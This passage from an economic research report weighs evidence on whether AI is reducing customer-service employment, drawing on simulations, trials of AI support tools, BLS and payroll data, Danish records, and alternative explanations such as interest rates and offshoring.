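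Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for the effect in customer support, because thousands of companies are automating it at the same time. It would appear as falling profits during mass layoffs, although they accept that displacement has not yet reached the necessary scale. Customer support alone seems unlikely to produce the effect, since representatives make up a very small share of most companies' customers. The model would matter more if AI displaced people in many occupations at once.

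### Jobs lost through hiring and through dismissal

*Displacement Is Endogenous* presents a simulation in which the strength of demand and the price of AI can be varied. The simulation has 300 people and 25 firms, and each firm starts with eight positions. People find openings slowly, while each AI system without a position applies to five firms every period. A firm fills an opening with the cheapest adequate applicant. It dismisses a person if an adequate AI is available and would save more over 12 periods than the dismissal costs. Firms also add positions when they expect to sell enough to pay for them.

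| AI's cost as share of human wage | Elasticity of demand | Fall in number of people employed | Dismissals per run |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 1.5 | 21.6 | 22 |
| 70% | 2 | 12.2 | 22 |
| 70% | 4 | 2.2 | 14 |
| 70% | 8 | 0.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2 | 22.4 | 0 |
| 100% | 2 | 27.7 | 0 |

With very elastic demand, employment hardly falls even though AI ends up with about a third of all positions, because firms grow enough to use both workers and AI. This supports the logic of the Jevons argument, but the elasticity here describes the demand facing a single firm. One firm can often win many customers by cutting its price because it takes them from rivals, but firms can't all do this at once.

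In the main version, where AI costs 70% of the human wage and the elasticity is 2, 12.2 jobs are lost. Reduced hiring accounts for 5.0 of them, because that many disappear even when a high firing cost rules out dismissals. Allowing dismissals adds the other 7.2. Only about four of the dismissed workers are still out of work at the end. The rest of the 7.2 are other people who did not get jobs because the dismissed workers were competing with them for openings.

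The split between dismissals and reduced hiring depends on the assumptions. When the elasticity is 1.5, reduced hiring accounts for 13.0 of the 21.6 lost jobs. When AI costs at least 90% of the human wage, firms dismiss nobody because the saving is too small to cover the cost of firing. Yet more people end up without work than when AI costs less. As with so-so automation, the smaller saving gives firms less reason to expand, while they still fill many openings with AI.

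The results at equal cost deserve less weight. AI wins openings there because it applies in every period and never fails screening, even though the human gets the job when the two cost the same. In a real support centre, a manager decides whether to buy the software, and has little reason to if it costs as much as a person and works no better. Wages in the simulation are also fixed, and its parameters don't describe any actual labour market. The simulation does show that a market can lose a substantial number of jobs to AI without any dismissals.

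### How attrition hides displacement

Support centres can reduce their staff quickly by not replacing people who leave, because so many do. If a centre with 1,000 representatives stops hiring for a year and 30% of them leave, 700 remain without any layoffs.

The 30% turnover rate is an assumption, and the result depends on how turnover is defined. Companies often divide the number of people who left during the year, including recent recruits, by the average headcount. During a hiring freeze, there are no new recruits to leave and the headcount keeps shrinking, so about 740 people would remain if turnover were 30% by that definition. At the rate of 11% a year implied by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections, 890 would remain. The 11% is a lower bound because it excludes people who move to another support centre, and it doesn't establish that 30% is typical.

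At either rate, a centre can automate a sizeable share of its work without layoffs. If AI removes 23% of the work, as in the earlier example, the centre needs about 770 of its 1,000 people. It would reach that number in roughly nine months with 30% leaving each year, or in a little over two years with 11% leaving.

If the company keeps the freeze all year and ends with 700 staff, only 230 of the 300 lost jobs correspond to work that AI took over. Losing the other 70 leaves the centre short of staff. Customers might wait longer, or the company might send some of the calls to a contractor. Someone who saw only the headcount could easily attribute all 300 losses to AI.

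A freeze can also make the AI look better than it is. New representatives take longer over each contact, so when a centre stops recruiting, its average handling time tends to fall as the remaining staff gain experience. The manager may attribute this to the AI and extend the freeze. If that is a mistake, correcting it takes time. Hiring and training new representatives can easily take three months or more, according to *A Practice-Oriented Overview of Call Center Workforce Planning*, and people keep leaving in the meantime.

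## Experiments with AI in support centres

Researchers can measure how much work AI saves in a real support centre by giving it to some representatives or customers and not to others, then comparing the results. Earlier experiments tested software that helps representatives write replies, and more recent ones test AI that answers customers itself.

### A tool that suggests replies

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 representatives who gave technical support by chat for a large American seller of business software. Most of the representatives were in the Philippines. They answered questions from small US businesses on topics such as payroll and tax, and the average chat took about 40 minutes.

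The tool used GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. The tool's developer trained it further on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those handled by the best representatives. It suggested replies and linked to help documents, but could not deal with customers directly. Representatives followed 38% of its suggestions on average.

The company gave the tool to 1,636 representatives, mainly between autumn 2020 and winter 2021. Only two people ran the training sessions and the budget was limited, so members of the same team got access in different months. The researchers could therefore compare the change in a representative's output after getting the tool with the change among colleagues who did not yet have it.

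Managers decided which representatives got the tool first, so this was not a full randomised experiment. The people they chose had already been resolving 2.0 chats an hour, compared with 1.7 among those who never got the tool. A comparison that ignores these individual differences gives a gain of 24%. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared representatives with their own earlier records and allowed for growing experience, the gain fell to 15%. A small randomised pilot had similar results.

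Chats became 8.5% shorter, and representatives handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed.

With the tool, the least skilled fifth of representatives resolved 36% more issues an hour, while the most skilled fifth had no significant gain and the quality of their work fell slightly. New recruits with the tool resolved 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a rate that recruits without it took eight to ten months to reach. Some of the improvement seems to have come from learning, because when the software crashed, representatives who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. However, crashes were rare and the estimates are imprecise.

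The tool was far weaker than current systems, which can look up an order and send the refund themselves. The 15% figure measures the effect of one product in 2020–21 and is not a reliable forecast for 2026.

### Converting the gain into staff

A representative who resolves 15% more issues an hour needs about 13% less time to resolve the same number (1/1.15 ≈ 0.87). If the volume of contacts stays constant, a centre with 1,000 representatives would then need 870. Brynjolfsson and colleagues roughly calculate the saving at 12%, which would fit a gain of about 14%.

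How many working hours AI saves depends on the workers' skill. A 36% productivity gain would cut the hours of the least skilled group by about 26%, while a team of the most skilled workers would save none. Support centres with high turnover have many novices, so they stand to save more than centres with a settled staff.

The tool may also reduce turnover. Among representatives with less than six months in the job, turnover was about 10 percentage points lower with the tool, from a base of 25%. This result is less certain, because the company may have given the tool to people it expected to stay. If it holds, a centre with such a tool will shrink more slowly when it stops hiring, but it will also have fewer vacancies to fill in normal times.

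### Alibaba's assistant

The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran a larger, randomised test (Ni, Wang and colleagues, *Generative AI in Action*, 2026). It gave an AI assistant to 2,895 representatives for four weeks in January and February 2024, while another 3,045 worked without it. The representatives dealt with returns, refunds and deliveries on the shopping site Taobao, in chats that lasted about eight minutes. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Representatives could send its text with one click, edit it or ignore it.

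Representatives mostly ignored the assistant. They used a suggestion in 21.5% of chats, and 18% of those with access never used one. On average, access to the assistant helped representatives identify the problem 7.9% faster but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%. Ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, 38% over the whole study, did not change. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant gave representatives no new powers, since the company's rules on what they could offer stayed the same.

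If shorter chats reduce staff time by the same proportion, a 1.1% saving is about 11 jobs in 1,000, compared with 130 in the American study. Alibaba's chats were much shorter and followed set procedures, which left less for an assistant to speed up. Low use also explains some of the difference, but not most of it, because Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant in every chat would have shortened chats by about 4%.

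The average also hides large differences between representatives. The researchers divided them into fifths by the ratings customers gave them before the trial.

| Measure | Weakest fifth | Strongest fifth |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of chats in which they used the assistant | 39.3% | 18.3% |
| Effect of access on time to identify the problem | −6.4% | −3.9% |
| Effect on length of chat | −5.7% | No significant change |
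| Effect on customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.81 | −0.28 |
| Effect on customers returning within three days | No significant change | +0.9 points |

The weakest representatives got faster, and their customers were much happier. The strongest representatives identified the problem sooner but took longer to reply. For them, using the assistant in every chat instead of none would have raised total response time by an estimated 9.0% and the share of customers who returned within ten minutes by 3.5 percentage points. At their actual rate of use, the estimated increases were about 1.6% and 0.6 points.

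Ni and colleagues suspect that the best representatives used the time they gained to work on other chats. Representatives typically had two or three chats open at once, and using the assistant increased the time the strongest fifth spent away from each customer by an estimated 27%. Half of the switches between chats were to one in its opening stage. The statistical evidence for the increase is fairly weak, but the researchers found little sign of the main alternative explanations, such as the top group getting harder cases or worse suggestions.

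"Strongest" is also relative here, because everyone in the trial had been in the job for less than a year, with an average of four months. The trial therefore doesn't show how the assistant would affect experienced workers.

In both studies the assistant narrowed the gap between good and bad representatives. With such a tool, a manager loses less by replacing an experienced representative with a lower-paid beginner. Centres could therefore hire more novices without changing how many people they employ, so such assistants don't easily explain the falling employment of young workers in national records.

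### AI that handles the contact itself

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 representatives. Of these, 302 supervised an AI system that conducted some chats by itself, while the other 345 handled all their chats personally. The AI was limited to standardised problems, which made up less than 10% of chats.

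The AI started 11,069 chats and finished 35% of them alone. Representatives took over the rest, either because monitoring software alerted them or because they decided to step in. The chats the AI finished alone made up less than 3.5% of the supervised representatives' chats. The next table compares the AI's chats with similar ones that people handled throughout.

| What happened | Share of AI's chats | Length | Customers returning within seven days | Rating (1 to 5) |
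|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No significant change | −0.86 |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the AI | 44.1% | +19.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Representative chose to take over | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

Customers whose chats the AI finished came back no more often than customers served by people, so the AI probably solved their problems about as well. They still rated it much lower, which Wang and colleagues attribute to how it communicated. However, the comparison relies on matching similar chats, and the AI's chats may have been easier in ways the researchers could not observe.

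Handovers used up much of the time the AI saved. They went worst when customers were already frustrated, partly because the representatives who took over made less effort, writing fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Among chats that qualified for AI, the average length fell by 16.8% and ratings by 0.41 points, but across all chats the average length fell by only 3.2%. Representatives gave more attention to the customers the AI couldn't serve, and those customers' ratings rose slightly.

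Trials published in 2026 report much larger savings. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) compares a service staffed only by people with one in which AI completes some chats and leaves the rest to representatives. The time representatives actively spent on each customer fell by 39%, from 227 seconds to 139. Reviewers who did not know which service had produced an answer found no significant difference in correctness. If the same saving applied to all of a centre's work, about 610 representatives could do the work of 1,000.

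Many companies have a bot, so some of the work a new AI system takes over was already automated. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes an eight-day trial of more than 35,000 conversations, in which either a company's existing scripted bot or a new AI system served customers. The scripted bot completed 63.3% of conversations without staff, and the AI system completed 80.8%. The share that needed a person was therefore 48% lower with the AI system (19.2% instead of 36.7%), but staff time per conversation was only 34% lower. If the automated conversations took no staff time, the remaining ones took about a quarter longer on average than with the scripted bot, as the staffing formula predicts when AI takes the easier contacts.

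Customers in that trial were slightly less satisfied with the new system, at 4.38 against 4.45 for the old bot. They asked for a human in 11.7% of conversations, almost the same as the old bot's 11.8%. A smaller trial in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) had a similar result. The developers changed an assistant so that it offered a human in 2.5% of its replies instead of 9.6%, but the share of customers who reached one fell only from 8.6% to 8.2%. A company evidently can't tell much about how many staff it needs from how often its AI system suggests a human.

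The digital bank Nubank tested three AI systems besides those for missing cards and overdue debts. The share of customers who finished without a human rose by 7.5 percentage points for questions about credit limits and by 4.8 for card management. It fell by 1.5 points for questions about the bank's products, which Gupta and colleagues blame on temporary technical failures. They also compared all five systems with expert human staff, using a score of how willing customers are to recommend the service. The AI scored between 1 and 10 points lower in four areas and 23.6 points lower with customers who had overdue debts. Nubank did not randomise this comparison, and its human staff receive the cases that the AI can't handle, so the gap might be larger if both served the same customers.

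*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a randomised trial in sales, run on 20 websites, where some visitors could chat with the site's own staff and others with Javo, an AI sales system. Among visitors who used the chat, 11.26% of those with the AI went on to buy, book or make a serious enquiry, against 11.20% of those with a human. Each AI conversation cost 1.8% as much as a human one. Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo. The AI also greeted visitors first, while the human staff used each site's usual chat window, so the two groups of visitors who started chatting may have differed. The result may not apply to support centres, because sales advice is easier to standardise than complaint handling.

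Wu and Zhu (2026) have registered a cleaner comparison of people and AI at a customer-service company, titled *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*. Students play customers with scripted enquiries and don't know whether a person or an AI is answering. The experiment was scheduled to run until the end of October 2026, with 574 enquiries going to people and 654 to the AI. The registration contains no results yet.

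Nearly all of this evidence comes from written chat, but American representatives mostly work by phone. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested six voice systems on deliberately hard simulated calls. The best system completed 44.7% of the calls and the worst 33.6%. A call to the best one cost about 21 cents, so reliability is a bigger obstacle than cost, at least for calls this hard.

### Why a trial can't count jobs

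These trials measure how much work a representative does per hour, or how many contacts never need a representative. The number of jobs also depends on how many customers make contact and on what managers do with the hours saved.

If AI makes a centre with 1,000 representatives 15% more productive, the volume of contacts stays constant and managers remove the spare hours, 870 people remain. If shorter queues encourage 15% more contacts, all 1,000 stay. Managers could also keep everyone and let them spend longer with each customer, or cut 300 people because they expect better AI next year. The measured productivity gain would be 15% in every case. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they did not design their study to measure effects on total employment and had no data on the company's overall demand for labour. They suggest firms might respond by hiring more novices or by developing AI that replaces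 people.

Randomising individual representatives works well for measuring productivity, because two people in the same centre face the same customers and rules. But it makes effects on jobs harder to measure, because a manager sets the headcount for the whole centre. If the AI assistant lets a company do without 50 people, the company may stop hiring or let go of people who never had the assistant. Comparing representatives with and without the assistant would then show little or no effect on jobs.

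The trials are also too short to show whether AI changes hiring. One of Alibaba's two trials lasted four weeks and the other 17 days, and the company gave the AI to all its representatives the day after each trial ended. By the time managers could have adjusted their hiring, there was no group without AI to compare with.

Companies also choose which contacts to include in a trial and which results to publish. A bank might test AI on lost cards but not on disputed payments, and a vendor whose product failed has little reason to write a paper about it. A saving of 39% on the contacts in a trial may be much smaller across the whole centre.

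Trial results can still help test a company's explanation for job cuts. If a company gave its representatives a tool like the one from 2020–21 and then dismissed half of them, the tool's 13% saving would be far too small to explain the cut. If AI completes most of the company's chats without staff, it is a more plausible reason for a large cut.

To measure AI's effect on jobs, researchers would have to introduce it in randomly chosen support centres and track payrolls there and at the other centres for a year or more. They would also have to count contractors' staff, since work can move to contractors. None of the trials described here did this.

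## Customer-service jobs in national employment records

The trials measured how much work AI saves, but they couldn't track the number of jobs. National statistics do, but they don't record why jobs disappeared. Economists therefore look for AI's effect by comparing occupations it could affect heavily with those it could barely affect, or companies that use AI with companies that don't.

### The official counts

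US employers had 130,180 fewer customer-service representatives in May 2025 than a year earlier, a fall of 4.8%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates these figures from its Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey, which covers more than 800 occupations.

The Bureau cautions against comparing the survey's results from year to year, because it designed the survey to describe employment at one point in time. Each estimate combines six rounds of employers' answers, collected six months apart. The estimate for May 2025 includes answers from as far back as November 2022 and shares four of its six rounds with the estimate for May 2024. Combining rounds tends to smooth out sudden changes, so the real fall could have been steeper than 4.8% or begun earlier.

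The Bureau's ten-year projections use a slightly larger count, which includes people the survey doesn't cover, such as the self-employed. This count fell from 2,814,000 representatives in 2024 to 2,666,000 in 2025, a drop of 148,000, or 5.3%. Some of the drop could reflect a change in how the Bureau estimates the total, since its latest profile gives no updated figure for 2024. But the survey's figures fell by nearly as much, so such a change probably doesn't explain most of the drop. The two counts aren't independent evidence, because the Bureau builds the larger one mainly from the survey.

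The Bureau expects employment to fall by another 141,800 jobs, or 5%, to 2,524,100 by 2035, with demand weakening most in retail. It also expects some companies to keep their own service centres for complex requests such as refunds, although AI systems already issue refunds at some companies.

Retail may also account for much of the recent fall. Retailers employed 17% of representatives in 2024 and 15% in 2025, or roughly 478,000 and 400,000 people. Because the Bureau rounds the percentages, the true fall in retail could be from about 50,000 to 105,000, or between a third and 70% of the total fall. Many of these people work in shops rather than call centres. If a store closes its service desk because customers now arrange returns in an app, it has automated the work, but not necessarily with conversational AI.

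Pay growth also fits this reading, since pay would probably rise more slowly if employers needed fewer representatives. Representatives' median hourly wage rose by 4.6% in the year to May 2025, from $20.59 to $21.53, compared with 3.0% for all occupations. But losing low-paid jobs also raises the median, even if nobody gets a pay rise, and retail representatives earned a median of only $17.49 in May 2024.

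A one-year fall also doesn't show whether the decline began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The best evidence on timing comes from payroll records, which cover AI-exposed occupations as a group.

### The claim about the 2034 forecast

Lewis draws a more dramatic conclusion from the official figures in *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early*, an article on the website of a company that sells voice AI. The article repeats a claim by the research firm CMP Research. It puts the 2025 workforce at 2,595,750, already below the 2,673,300 that it says the Bureau projected for 2034, and reports that more than 218,000 jobs disappeared in a single year.

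The figure of 2,595,750 comes from the occupational survey, but the forecast is based on the larger count. The loss of 218,000 appears to come from mixing the two counts, since it is almost exactly the larger count for 2024 minus the survey's count for 2025.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Jobs lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Survey with survey | 2,725,930 | 2,595,750 | 130,180 |
| Larger count with larger count | 2,814,000 | 2,666,000 | 148,000 |
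| Larger count with survey | 2,814,000 | 2,595,750 | 218,250 |

On the larger count, the 2025 workforce was still 5,700 above the 2,660,300 that the Bureau had projected for 2034. Applying the Bureau's projected percentage decline to the survey would give a 2034 level of about 2,577,000, which is about 19,000 below the survey's 2025 figure. The claim is narrowly wrong. On the larger count, the occupation lost 96% as many jobs in one year as the Bureau had expected it to lose in ten years, and on the survey it lost 87% as many.

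The Bureau has since projected a further 5% decline from the lower base. If the 2024 figure stands, the two editions together imply a loss of about 290,000 jobs between 2024 and 2035, or 10%, nearly twice the original forecast.

CMP Research sees the drop as a sign that automation may be changing the workforce faster than anyone projected. That may be right, but a missed forecast doesn't show what caused the drop. The Bureau's forecast would have been just as far off if companies had moved the same number of jobs abroad.

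### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records let researchers separate workers by age. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the US, to follow employment up to June 2026. Its main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, all at companies that stayed with ADP from January 2021 onwards.

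The measure of AI exposure uses GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could speed up or take over each of an occupation's tasks. Occupations are then sorted into five groups, from least to most exposed. Customer-service representatives are the second-largest occupation in the most exposed group.

Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 6% in the whole sample. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in each category at the start, there were about 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the others by June 2026. Since 89 is 19% less than 110, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with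 the others. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

The study shows customer-service representatives only in an appendix chart, without the numbers, so the 19% gap is not a figure for customer service. Young representatives do follow the general pattern, though. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the study's results every month, reports "noticeable declines" among representatives aged 22 to 25 and 26 to 30, and growth in all the older groups.

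The makeup of the payroll sample may explain why older representatives became more numerous in it while the occupation shrank nationally. The sample includes only companies that survived and stayed with ADP, and their total employment grew by 6.3% while US payrolls grew by 3.1%. A contract call centre that closed would drop out of the sample. Retailers are also underrepresented, and the main results leave out part-time staff.

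Job losses among young representatives can't account for the whole national decline either. If a tenth of all representatives were aged 22 to 25 and their number fell by 20%, the occupation would shrink by only 2%, whereas the official counts fell by about 5% in a single year.

#### Fewer people hired

Employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell behind employment in the least exposed because companies hired fewer of them. Departures don't explain the gap. Young workers became less likely to leave their employers after 2022, and this drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure.

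Brynjolfsson and colleagues see this as the opposite of what displacement would imply, because they use "displacement" to mean people losing jobs they already have. This report uses the term more broadly, to include jobs left unfilled because of AI. About 11% of representatives leave the occupation each year, so companies could produce a 5% fall by hiring replacements for only about half of them.

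Job advertisements also show a change in hiring. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, analysed a sample of 9.4 million US postings from January 2021 to June 2025. They scored each advertisement by how many of the listed tasks AI could speed up. The average score declined from the third quarter of 2023. Companies' shift towards lower-scoring jobs accounted for 52% of the decline, changes to the tasks listed for similar jobs accounted for 39%, and the interaction between the two accounted for the rest.

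Those results cover all occupations, but the changes in tasks can affect the count of customer-service representatives. If a company adds sales or account management to a support job, employment records may list it under another occupation. The official number of representatives would then fall without anyone losing work.

#### Signs that point to AI

The decline among young workers is largest in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from Anthropic, which classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the user delegates a task or works through it with the AI. Occupations one standard deviation higher on delegation had 8 to 10% lower employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25, while collaborative use had no such association. Customer-service representatives are among the occupations with the most delegation in the more recent data.

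Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the highest use of Claude relative to their labour force, and it fell least in the states with the lowest use. One would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, but states that adopt AI early also differ in other ways, including the industries they depend on.

Neither measure captures a company's own service software very well. If an airline installs an AI system that answers passengers, its representatives may never use Claude. The conversation data indicate what kind of work people are willing to delegate, but companies' purchases of service systems would be more direct evidence of how they use AI in customer service. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't match payrolls to individual companies' use of AI because ADP removes the companies' identities.

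### Education, earlier trends and other surveys

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal, and three of their own checks weaken the case against AI.

In the sample that goes back to 2018, employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap was 9 points, and the statistical evidence for it was weak. In the sample that starts in 2021, the same comparison reduced the gap from 19 points to 6, and it was no longer statistically significant.

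The better figure depends on why education matters. If AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn from textbooks, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. If the pandemic left recent graduates with weaker skills, the adjustment correctly removes the effect of a different cause. The second explanation fits customer service less well, since most employers ask for only a high school diploma. In occupations with few graduates, the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI also extends to workers up to age 30, as does the decline among customer-service representatives.

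The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that loss reversed the earlier gain by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The other 17 took the most exposed occupations below their pre-pandemic position relative to the least exposed. Some of this later decline may also have causes other than AI. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the fall becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of adjustments, and the earlier declines probably had little to do with AI.

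The last check compares the payroll sample with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in the survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The gaps are similar in professional services, information and finance (23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey) but differ more in trade, transport and utilities (10.9 and 4.9). The evidence is therefore more convincing for young people at banks and insurers than for those at retailers. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of the overall disagreement.

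Comparisons inside companies also provide weaker evidence than they did in 2025. A company in trouble may cut all its young staff, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers in different occupations at the same company. They found that employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 7% relative to the least exposed fifth. The 2025 version of the paper, which used stricter sample rules, found an 11% fall. Applying those rules to the current data gives a 5% fall, which is not statistically significant. The result for the next most exposed fifth, which doesn't include customer service, held up better.

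Summarizing the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that these results raise legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused and how well the pattern describes the wider economy. They do not regard any single study, including their own, as definitive.

### Denmark

Danish researchers can see more than American researchers because Danish government records link workers to their employers. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard combined these records with two surveys on AI chatbot use, from late 2023 and 2024. The surveys covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support.

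Humlum and Vestergaard compared how hours and earnings changed for people who used chatbots and for similar people who did not, and made the same comparison between workplaces. After two years, the differences were close to zero, and the estimates ruled out effects larger than 2%. Heavy users and early adopters showed no effect either. However, people who used AI changed occupation and took on different tasks more often.

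In the later version of the research, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found the same age pattern in Denmark that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the US, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). But the changes at individual companies were unrelated to whether the company encouraged its staff to use AI.

This finding counts against the view that AI caused the decline in young workers' employment. If employers cut junior hiring because AI does the work, the cuts should be larger where employers promote AI. It seems more likely that something else made employers hire fewer young people in these occupations, regardless of their views on chatbots.

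However, encouraging staff to use a chatbot is different from installing a system that answers customers. A telecoms company could discourage its representatives from using ChatGPT and still send half its customers to an AI system. The comparison also would not measure effects that reach every company, such as customers asking a chatbot for help instead of phoning, or companies delaying hiring because they expect to use AI later.

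In the United States, by contrast, research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026), cited by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, found that junior employment fell sharply at companies that adopted AI compared with companies that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. But companies choose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway. In Denmark, this bias could run in the opposite direction, because companies that encouraged AI may have been growing faster than others.

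### How much displacement could these studies miss?

Several American studies have compared workers of all ages in occupations more and less exposed to AI and found no clear difference in employment. The Budget Lab at Yale University, for example, found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in employment in data from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. AI may have had no effect, or the data may be too noisy to show one.

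Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, worked out how much displacement could go unnoticed. They started with AI use. American workers spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. By these reports, each hour spent using AI saved a little over a third of an hour, or 0.36 hours in the main comparison.

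Suppose employers turned every saved hour into a lost job. Meng and Chen express the effect of AI on employment in an occupation as

*change in log employment = −q × share of work time spent using AI*

where *q* measures how strongly employment responds. If employers cut jobs in full proportion to the time saved, *q* would be 0.36. In an occupation where people used AI for 10% of their time, employment would then be about 3.5% lower than otherwise.

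Meng and Chen then reran the Budget Lab's comparison with data up to early 2026. Employment grew about 1.3% more in exposed occupations than in others, but the margin of error ran from 5.0% less to 7.6% more. The lower end corresponds to a *q* of 0.39, which is above the benchmark of 0.36, so the data can't rule out that employers converted all the saved time into lower employment. A second comparison, modelled on work by Chandar, gave 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

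These results are close to the threshold for ruling out full conversion. In an earlier calculation with 499 random resamples of the data, one variant had seemed to rule it out. After Meng and Chen increased the number of resamples to almost 2 million, that variant's upper limit was 0.38, which no longer ruled out full conversion. They also made several choices about which occupations to include after seeing the results, and they assume that employment responds equally strongly to AI use in every occupation.

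Across 686 occupations in the occupational survey, the more exposed ones grew slightly less between May 2022 and May 2025, but the difference could easily be chance. The margin of error would have to be 51 to 64% smaller for such a result to rule out full conversion.

A null result is therefore weak evidence against displacement on the scale that current use would allow. If workers save about 2% of their hours nationally, converting all of that time into job cuts would reduce employment by only about 2%. The studies are stronger evidence against claims that AI has already eliminated a large share of office work.

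The Danish data are more informative. Meng and Chen use Humlum and Vestergaard's results to calculate that employers could have turned at most about a third of the time AI saved into lost jobs for young workers. The calculation assumes that the number of older workers stayed the same and that newly encouraged users save as much time as existing ones. Meng and Chen keep the figure separate from their American estimates because it measures a different response.

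All these calculations fit customer service poorly. They start from the time workers spend using AI, but a system that answers customers by itself reduces representatives' work without their using it. A support centre could lose half its contacts to such a system while its staff reported no AI use. The trials described earlier also found savings much larger than 2%, from 13% with an early assistant to 39% with a system that finished some chats alone. A cut of that size in one occupation could go unnoticed in an average across hundreds. To find it, researchers would need to study customer service separately and record which companies had installed AI systems for their customers.

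### Interest rates, overhiring and work sent abroad

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and discourage hiring, so they could explain a decline that people blame on AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this using estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rates. Adjusting for rates only reduced the gap for young workers in the most exposed occupations from 17.9 points to 17.8. Interest rates most affect employment in construction and similar jobs, few of which are exposed to AI.

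The test is imperfect because its estimates come from interest-rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries. Tucker (2026), a US Census Bureau researcher, found a somewhat larger role for rates. In government records, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell 12.4% in relative terms in the industries most exposed to AI, and Meng and Chen report that Tucker attributes up to a quarter of that decline to monetary policy. The gap in the payroll data has continued to widen since rates peaked, which is hard to explain by rates alone.

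A general hiring slump is a more plausible explanation. Since 2022, both hiring and departures have fallen in every age group, in occupations more and less exposed to AI. When companies keep their current staff and hire few others, people looking for a first job suffer most. Meng and Chen point to similar relative declines for young workers in exposed occupations during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. Customer service has high turnover, so a hiring slump would shrink it quickly.

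Pandemic overhiring explains part of the timeline. Companies that moved their sales online in 2020 may have hired more support staff than they later needed, and some executives now cite this as the reason for cuts. In the payroll data, occupations exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic but had lost their lead over other occupations by late 2022. If companies had only been correcting for overhiring, the decline should have stopped then. A particular company may still have had too many representatives in 2024, so the national data can't show whether overhiring explains its cuts.

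Offshoring is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Jobs that people can do from home are easier to move abroad, and many of them are also exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that remote work could account for the decline in junior hiring in exposed occupations. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll data, AI exposure still predicted the decline after they allowed for remote work, while remote work no longer did. The results probably differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payroll data.

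Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a decline in AI-exposed occupations that people can't do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Offshoring can't easily explain those losses, but it could still explain losses in customer service, where companies have sent phone work abroad for decades. American payroll records don't show whether a representative's calls now go to an AI system or to workers in Manila. Only employment data from the countries that receive the work can help distinguish the two.

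## Call-centre jobs in the Philippines, India and other outsourcing countries

If AI were replacing support staff everywhere, the Philippines, India and other outsourcing countries should be losing support jobs too. If companies were only moving the work there, these countries should be gaining roughly as many jobs as richer countries lose.

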